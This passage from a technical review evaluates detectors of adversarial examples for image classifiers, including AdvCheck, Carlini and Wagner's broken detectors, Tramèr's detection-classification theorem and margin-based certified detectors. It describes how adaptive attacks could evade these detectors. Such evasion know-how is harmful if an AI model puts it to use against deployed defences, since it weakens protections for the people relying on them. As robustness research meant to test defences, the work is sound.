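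The CIFAR-10 perturbations are also large, about three times as long as a change of 8/255 to every value, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would do against changes of that smaller size. It also gives no figure for how many attacks both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, which is the attacker's goal.

### The adaptive test of AdvCheck

Chen and colleagues attacked AdvCheck by minimizing

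MSE(μ(x), μ(x′)) − λ · J(x′).

Here μ is the layer gradient, MSE is the mean squared difference between the gradients at the clean image x and the altered image x′, and J is the loss for the true class. A smaller λ gives more weight to matching the clean gradient and less to fooling the classifier. They ran ten iterations with each of four values of λ on two networks. The "both" columns below give the share of attempts that fooled the classifier and escaped detection, calculated from the other two:

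| λ | ResNet20: fooled | ResNet20: detected | ResNet20: both | MobileNetV1: fooled | MobileNetV1: detected | MobileNetV1: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 3.3% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| 1.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 3.7% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 94.0% | 84.2% | 14.9% |
| 0.8 | 84.2% | 90.9% | 7.7% | 90.0% | 81.6% | 16.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that AdvCheck remains reliable against such attacks. But detection generally fell as λ decreased, and it was lowest at 0.8, the smallest value they tried. At that value the attack still fooled the classifier at least 84% of the time, so it could have put much more weight on evading the detector. Values such as 0.1 or 0.01 might have produced far more evasions.

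A real attacker could also try all four values on each image and keep any result that worked. On MobileNetV1, this would succeed for at least 16.6% of images, if the same images escaped each time, and for up to 43% if different images did.

The choice of ten iterations is questionable too. Chen and colleagues stopped there because the success rate had stabilized, but that rate measures only how often the attack fooled the classifier. Evading the detector may take more iterations. They also don't state a perturbation budget for this test.

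The attack's objective has a more basic weakness. It rewards matching the layer gradient of the original image, but the attacker only needs the detector to output "benign". Because the detector is a small fully connected network, the attacker could optimize its output directly. Also, if μ is the gradient of a logit, as in the definition, it depends only on the predicted class in the standard designs of ResNet20 and MobileNetV1, so the matching term can't guide the attack.

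If the code uses the softmax probability instead, the matching term can guide the attack. But the clean image's gradient is still an awkward target, because its direction belongs to the original class. An attacker would do better to imitate clean images of the class the network now predicts, or to increase the network's confidence until the gradient almost vanishes.

### What a convincing test would add

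A stronger test of AdvCheck would attack the detector's own output, adjust the weighting separately for each image and continue until the number of joint successes stops growing. It would include a high-confidence attack with a budget of 8/255, since the confidence gradient should be small there even if the attacker ignores the detector. It would also repeat the attack with increasing budgets. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with a real photograph of another class, so success should approach 100%, and a rate far below that would mean the attack is faulty.

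*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting only the most effective one for each image. If two attacks each get past a detector on a different half of the images, an attacker who can choose between them always succeeds, but averaging their results would make the detector look 50% effective. The paper also compares the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If the developers change the defence in response to the result, they need a new attack designed for the new version.

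Carlini and Wagner also recommend that researchers report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, test on more than MNIST and release their code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because the code wasn't public, even after they contacted the developers.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

These recommendations come from Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors from seven papers. Some of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognize attacks. Others used statistics of the pixels or activations, and two changed the input or the network slightly and checked the effect on the output. Six of the ten were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them.

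An informed attacker defeated all ten. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation for some of them:

| Detector | Data | Without detector | Evading detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for attacks | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of the last hidden layer's activations | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
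| Uncertainty when neurons are switched off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Uncertainty when neurons are switched off at random | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The last detector was the hardest to defeat. The first attack on it, which combined the classifier and detector in one objective, failed because the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The detector's uncertainty score depended on softmax probabilities, which vary by orders of magnitude, so no constant weight c balanced fooling the classifier and evading the detector well. A second attack used logits from several randomly altered copies of the network in its objective and succeeded 98% of the time.

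If the evaluation had ended with the first attack, the detector would have seemed fairly strong. The test of AdvCheck could have the same problem, because confidence gradients vary just as widely.

Carlini and Wagner also found that results on MNIST often don't hold for other images. One detector worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are nearly always zero and ordinary attacks change them. This is a quirk of the data set, and an attacker can leave those pixels alone. The density detector was the most effective on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial image as more natural than the original 80% of the time. This is a reason to give Dhaliwal and Shintre's results on CIFAR-10 more weight than those on MNIST.

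Keeping the detector secret may not help much. In one test on MNIST, the attacker knew how the defender had trained the system but had only a copy trained on different data. Adversarial examples made for the copy fooled the real system 98% of the time. Their perturbations had an average length of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended network.

By 2020, adaptive tests had become standard, but many were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, even though the developers had attempted adaptive evaluations themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

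One of the thirteen defenses, from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), is closely related to gradient-based detection. It relies on two properties of clean images. Random noise rarely changes their predicted class, but an attack that follows the gradient can quickly reach a nearby decision boundary. Both properties seem hard for an attacker to imitate at once, because noise easily changes the class of an example just past the boundary, while a high-confidence example may lie too far away to have the second property.

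But the two properties are compatible, since clean images have both. A linear margin shows why. Suppose an input is 0.2 from the boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 3,072 values. The noise has a length of about 2.8, fourteen times the distance to the boundary, but it is almost at right angles to the gradient. To change the class, its component along the gradient would have to reach four standard deviations, which almost never happens.

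The same calculation applies on the other side of the boundary. An adversarial example 0.2 inside the wrong class also withstands the noise and is close to a boundary, so the attacker can pass both tests by stopping at a suitable distance. Using two signals narrows the range of inputs the detector accepts, but adversarial examples can still fall within it.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tailor them to each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) later automated part of this process with a tool that searches for a suitable attack by combining components of earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it was about as strong or stronger. Passing AutoAttack therefore doesn't establish that a defence is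 robust, especially when the defence is a detector that AutoAttack doesn't take into account.

### Detector papers from late 2026

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show how detector evaluations have changed. The same two researchers wrote both, so the papers are not independent. Neither paper's detector uses gradients as its signal.

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) adapt a detector of unusual activations to protect a new classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the larger photographs of STL-10, using four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, each with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The average AUC was 87.7%, but only 70.8% of the detector's decisions were correct at its fixed threshold.

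The results for individual attacks are odd. The detector's AUC was 83.6% for FGSM, which takes one step, but 91.2% for an attack with 100 steps. More steps towards the same goal should make an attack harder to detect. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The objective gave equal weight to the classifier's loss and the detector's loss. The classifier's loss can keep growing long after the prediction is wrong, so a long attack may spend its steps increasing it instead of evading the detector.
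- The classifier still got 9% of the attacked images right on average. If most of these came from FGSM, many of its images were failed attacks, which may look more like clean inputs.

In the first case, a better weighting would probably lower the AUC. In the second, the FGSM result is misleadingly low. The published averages don't show which case is right.

The second paper has a stricter test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second network, the verifier, on examples designed to fool both it and the classifier. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives the classifier's prediction too low a probability. For each test, they collected 1,000 examples that had fooled the classifier, checked that every one was within the budget, and counted how many the detector accepted. They also attacked four simpler detectors through those detectors' own scores. The table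 gives the share of successful attacks that escaped detection, with the verifier set to flag about 5% of clean inputs:

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, PGD | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy (a score from all logits), PGD | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance between activations, PGD | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations, PGD | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
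| Verifier, PGD | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The first row is the most relevant to gradient-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, the confidence detector's AUC was 2.7%, so the attacked images looked less suspicious than nearly all clean ones. A threshold on the confidence gradient would probably fail in the same way.

The verifier did much better, but over half of the L∞ attacks still evaded it. Its advantage came almost entirely from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded detection, compared with 53.8% for the full verifier in the same experiment. The verifier learns to give altered images their original label, so it is a classifier trained to be robust. This fits theoretical results that link detection closely to robust classification.

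The protection didn't extend to L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The L2 budget of 3.0 was large, since changing every value in these images by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. STL-10 images have nine times as many values at their original size. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far used them at that size, the same budget allowed a much smaller change to each value, which could explain why fewer attacks escaped detection there.

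## Can any detector be guaranteed to catch every attack?

A proof can cover every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has thought of. A detector that rejects every input would also catch every attack, so a guarantee is only useful if the false positive rate is low. One theorem shows that a detector that rarely misses attacks and rarely rejects clean inputs could be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to build. Detectors with proven guarantees exist, but they reject many clean inputs if the classifier they protect is fragile.

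### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) treats the classifier and its detector as one system. The system protects a clean image at distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies the image, and either rejects or correctly classifies each altered version within ε. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of images it protects.

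Tramèr proved that anyone with such a system can build an ordinary classifier, one that never rejects anything, whose robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on the input. If the system accepts the input, output the class it predicts.
2. If the system rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the system accepts, and output the class predicted for that one.
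3. If there is no such input, output a random class.

To see why this works, suppose that the system protects a clean image x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x′, the predicted class is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x′, the search in step 2 must succeed, because the system accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x′. Step 3 is therefore never needed. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x, and the system accepts it, so its predicted class is also correct.

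Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect up to four errors in a message, a receiver can correct up to two by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. But researchers can use it to compare a detector's results with those of robust classifiers, which they have tested much more thoroughly.

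Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of each input and rejects the input if the classifier gives any point there a different class. Suppose the classifier is robust on x, and an attacker finds a misclassified x′ within ε of x. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within ε/2 of x′, so the detector finds the different class and rejects x′. The detector accepts only the clean images on which the classifier is robust, so its accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

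### Fourteen published detectors

Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr calculates a lower limit for it from the rates they do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − classifier's error rate − false positive rate − share of attacks missed.

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks within an L2 budget of 4.0, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. Subtracting these rates and the classifier's 5% error rate from 100% would give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.0. The best known classifier reached 10% at that distance.

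Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors and found that the published results of 12 implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. They include LID, which served as a comparison for GraN, and NIC, which checks whether neurons activate in their usual patterns. The table also gives results for detectors by Miller, Lee and Yu and their colleagues, and for the one by Roth and colleagues:

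| Detector | Data | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

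Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of the 12 detectors, but the robustness implied by Yu and colleagues' detector exceeds the state of the art by only two percentage points. Roth and colleagues' detector is one of the two that pass the check, but passing isn't evidence that a detector works, because the check only identifies implausibly good results.

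Most of the papers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats such results as worst-case estimates because the detectors' developers presented them as evidence of general protection. He explains the implausible results by arguing that stronger attacks would have found many more failures.

A very slow classifier might really be this robust, but Tramèr replies that lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses its extra computation only after training.

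Later results weaken this reply a little. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the best CIFAR-10 entry from 2021 without extra real images has 66.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. A 2024 entry, also without extra real images, reaches 73.7% with a larger network and 300 million synthetic images instead of 100 million. More computation can therefore increase robustness without more real data, though the gain is small compared with what some of the detectors' results imply.

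### The classifier that AdvCheck implies

AdvCheck wasn't among the 14, but the rates that Chen and colleagues report are enough for the same check. Their VGG19 for CIFAR-10 has an error rate of 8.96%. The detector flagged no clean images and missed 0.15% of PGD examples with a stated L∞ budget of 0.3. The robust accuracy with detection would then be

100% − 8.96% − 0% − 0.15% = 90.9%.

This implies a classifier that is 90.9% accurate under any attack of size 0.15, or about 38/255.

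The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.7%, at a perturbation budget of only 8/255. The same classifier labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on RobustBench, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on that leaderboard, none published after 2024.

Accuracy falls quickly at larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with adversarial training had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Guessing would give 10%. The record-holding network would presumably do better at 32/255, but 90.9% at an even larger budget is not plausible.

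Chen and colleagues' attack library may have searched for smaller perturbations than the stated budget allowed. Even if no perturbation had exceeded 16/255, the result would imply 90.9% accuracy at 8/255, which is 17 percentage points above the record. The perturbations would have to be much smaller than 16/255 for the result to match known classifiers.

More likely, the 99.85% detection rate holds for the attacks tested but not for every attack within the budget. This is a reason to expect that a better adaptive attack would defeat AdvCheck, even if the adaptive test by Chen and colleagues is sound. The same check can't be applied to that test because they don't state its budget.

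### A margin limit for every attack

Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that an attack from x to x′ must lower the original class's logit relative to the new class's by at least m(x) + m(x′), the sum of the margins at the two points.

Suppose that the network has a Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, so that a perturbation of length ε changes the whole list of logits by a distance of at most Lε. The difference between two logits can then change by at most √2·L·ε. It changes by exactly this much if one logit rises by Lε/√2, another falls by the same amount and the rest stay the same. Therefore

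m(x′) ≤ √2·L·ε − m(x).

A detector doesn't know m(x), but a margin for the predicted class is never negative, so every successful attack within the budget has a margin of at most √2·L·ε. A detector that flags every input with a margin at or below this limit will catch all of these attacks. For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector, because no perturbation within the budget can both change the class and produce a larger margin.

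A useful value of L is hard to find. The product of the weight norms is valid, but it was at least 10¹² for the CIFAR networks of Finlay and colleagues. With this value and a budget of 0.1, the limit on the margin would be more than 10¹¹, so the detector would reject every input.

A gradient bound for a small region can be much lower than the global one, up to eight times lower in experiments by Hein and Andriushchenko. Local bounds work for detection too, because the clean original of any attack lies within ε of the input that the detector receives. If a program can prove that the prediction is constant within ε of an input, that input can't be a successful attack of size ε or less. The detector can accept the inputs for which it has this proof and reject all others.

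This detector rejects every clean input for which the proof fails, and proofs often fail even for robust inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko tested MNIST classifiers that compare an image with stored training images. The average distance they could prove safe was between 0.037 and 0.058, while the smallest attacks they found had average lengths of 1.91 to 3.12. They attribute much of this gap to a loose bound for this type of classifier.

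### Why does the margin rule beat the radius test?

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by designing networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues used one of these, SortNet, whose constant is 1, to compare their margin rule with a test that flags an input if its certified radius is below ε. The certified radius is the distance within which the prediction provably can't change. Both flagged every attack on CIFAR-10, but the margin rule flagged far fewer clean images:

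| L2 budget | Clean images flagged, radius test | Clean images flagged, margin rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

The difference between the two tests is puzzling because they should be identical, and the paper doesn't explain it. The certified radius is the margin divided by cL, where c is √2 for the L2 norm and 2 for L∞, so a radius below ε means a margin below cLε, which is the margin rule.

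The two tests may have used different values of c. SortNet has a constant of 1 in the L∞ norm by design, so the radius test may have used c = 2, while the margin rule used √2. The radius test would then flag margins below 0.20, 0.60, 1.00 and 2.00 at the four budgets, and the margin rule those below 0.14, 0.42, 0.71 and 1.41. The false positive rate rises with the limit across all eight, except that it is 59.0% at 0.60 and 58.5% at 0.71. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. An implementation that subtracted some estimate of the clean margin m(x) would also have a lower false positive rate.

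If different constants are the reason, the lower rates may not come with a guarantee. A constant of 1 in L∞ means only that no single logit changes by more than ε. One logit could rise by ε while another falls by ε, so their difference could change by 2ε, and only the higher limit would be safe. Both tests caught every attack, but this doesn't show that the lower limit is safe, because the attacks may not have come close to the worst case.

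The paper's discussion also gives a false positive rate of 35% to 41% for the fully certified detector at ε = 0.5, but in its results those are the rates for two detectors that estimate L. The certified detector's rate there is 58.5%.

### Replacing the constant with an estimate

For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate the constant separately for each input. Their first detector attacks the input itself. It takes ten gradient steps away from the predicted class, stays within a distance of ε and stops if the prediction changes. If z is the input and w is the altered copy, the estimate is

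L′ = (m(z) − m(w)) / (√2·ε),

where both margins use the class predicted for z as the reference, so m(w) is negative if the prediction has changed. The detector uses w in place of the unknown clean original and flags the input if

m(z) + m(w) ≤ √2·L′·ε.

The right-hand side equals m(z) − m(w), so the rule reduces to m(w) ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an input exactly when the detector's own attack on it changes the prediction or produces a tie. This simplification isn't in the paper, but it follows directly from the published algorithm. It shows that the detector closely resembles A²D, which also attacks its input.

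The simplified rule also shows why the detector catches so many attacks. An adversarial input lies within ε of its clean original, which has a different predicted class, so some change of at most ε always flips the prediction. A perfect search would always find such a change, so the detector can miss an attack only if its ten steps fail to find one.

The second detector also takes ten gradient steps in the opposite direction, towards a nearby input c that the network assigns to the same class with a larger margin. If d is the distance from z to c, and D is the distance from c to w (or ε, if that is larger), the rule is to flag the input if

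d + ε ≥ D · (m(c) + m(w)) / (m(c) − m(w)).

If the prediction for w has changed, m(w) is zero or negative and the fraction is at most 1. Since w is within ε of z, D is at most d + ε, so the detector flags the input. It therefore flags everything that the first detector flags with the same copy w, plus some inputs for which the attack came close to changing the prediction. This fits the results on the standard CIFAR-10 VGG16, where its false positive rate was at most 1.1 percentage points higher than the first detector's.

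Zhang and colleagues prove that the first detector catches an attack if L′ is at least as large as the slope implied by the attack, (m(x) + m(x′)) / (√2·‖x′ − x‖). For an attack that uses the whole budget, this condition becomes m(w) ≤ −m(x), which means that the detector's altered copy w must be at least as far outside the attacker's chosen class, measured by margin, as the clean original x was inside its own. The second detector has a similar condition on the slope between x and c, and the detector's own attack must also have changed the prediction.

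Checking either condition requires the clean original, which a deployed detector doesn't have. Researchers can calculate afterwards what share of their test attacks met the condition, which Zhang and colleagues report as the certified share. But an operator can't tell whether a particular input is covered, and the share measured on one set of attacks doesn't limit what another attack can do. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for a network whose constant is known.

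### How many clean inputs do the detectors reject?

The table gives results for the second detector, with L2 budgets throughout:

| Classifier | Budget | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 with adversarial training | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | not reported |
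| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

These budgets are small. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about 2.3 colour levels, and a change of 1.0 over an ImageNet image of the usual size shifts each value by about 0.7 levels. Zhang and colleagues also tried L∞ budgets on the standard VGG16. The second detector flagged 80% of clean images at 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255, which is a quarter of the usual budget.

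The detectors are fast enough to be practical. On ImageNet, the first took 0.19 seconds per image and the second 0.42 seconds. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by classifying hundreds of noisy copies of the image, took 3.76 seconds.

### The adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the margin limit. The attacker used 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer, to search within the budget for a misclassified input with the largest possible margin. On CIFAR-10, both detectors caught every successful attack. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of all attempts fooled the classifier and escaped the first detector. For the second detector, the figure was at most 0.9%.

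The ImageNet figures are low partly because the attack often failed to fool the classifier. At a budget of 0.1, it succeeded on 14.1% of images, and the first detector missed 12.6% of those. The overall evasion rate was therefore only 1.8%, but the 12.6% miss rate would matter more to an attacker who can choose which image to alter.

The certified share fell sharply under this attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, it was 9.0% for the first detector, compared with 76.4% under an ordinary attack. The attacker pushes the input further into the wrong class, which makes it harder for the detector's own attack to move it equally far back out. Zhang and colleagues restored most of the certified share by running several searches and keeping the largest L′. In the same test, this raised the share to 98.0%. On ordinary inputs, it added 2.0 percentage points to the false positive rate and increased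 the time per image from 22 to 201 milliseconds.

Maximizing the margin is a reasonable attack on the theoretical rule, but it doesn't target the local estimate that the practical detectors use. To evade the first detector, an attacker needs a misclassified input whose prediction doesn't change under the detector's ten steps, whatever the input's margin. The attacker could run the same ten steps on each candidate during the attack and reject any whose prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, so the 0% on CIFAR-10 may be too optimistic.

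The search has a weakness that such an attack might exploit. Each step changes every value by ε/10, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a change with an L2 length of about 5.5ε. The detector then shrinks the total change back to a length of ε, so each step largely overwrites the previous ones. When the same kind of search was used as an attack on ImageNet with a budget of 0.1, it changed the prediction for 4.7% of images, a third as many as the attack with Adam.

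A defender can respond by searching harder, and unlike with AdvCheck, there is always a change in prediction to find. But a better search would also change the prediction for more clean images, which would increase the false positive rate.

### False positives and fragile classifiers

Since the first detector flags an input when a change within ε flips its prediction, its false positive rate measures how often the classifier isn't robust at ε. The adaptive attack measures nearly the same thing, because it also starts from clean images and tries to change their class. On the CIFAR-10 VGG16, the two sets of figures are close:

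| L2 budget | Images on which the adaptive attack fooled the classifier | Clean images flagged by the first detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.4% | 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 26.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.3 | 80.7% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 92.7% |

This explains why adversarial training reduced the false positive rate so much with no change to the detector. The training made the classifier more robust, so fewer clean images had a differently classified input nearby. Training on images with added noise also reduced the second detector's false positive rate, to 51.5% at a budget of 0.5.

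Tramèr's theorems leave some room for improvement, because his detector needs to search only to a distance of ε/2, half as far as the first detector. On the standard VGG16, the first detector flagged 55.4% of clean images at a budget of 0.2 and 29.4% at 0.1. Searching to 0.1 would protect against attacks of size 0.2 while rejecting about half as many clean images.

The shorter search guarantees protection only for clean images that the detector accepts. If a clean image is very close to the boundary, the detector rejects it, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 may be able to push it more than 0.1 past the boundary, where the shorter search finds nothing and the detector accepts the attack. Under Tramèr's measure, such an image is already a failure because the system rejects it when it is clean. For an operator who mainly wants to stop attacks, the longer search is safer.

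The best certified systems that Tramèr compared were already close to the limit, and no detector can do much better unless a more robust classifier is also possible. One classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies that a detector can reach 39% at 8/255. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255, and it runs efficiently.

Zhang and colleagues' results also pass the check that AdvCheck's fail. With adversarial training and attacks limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, their detector flagged 32.2% of clean images and missed 0.4% of attacks. Its robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most about 67%, even before subtracting the classifier's own errors. These rates imply a classifier with at most that robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.25, and by 2022 researchers already had a classifier with 66% robust accuracy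 at the larger distance of 0.85.
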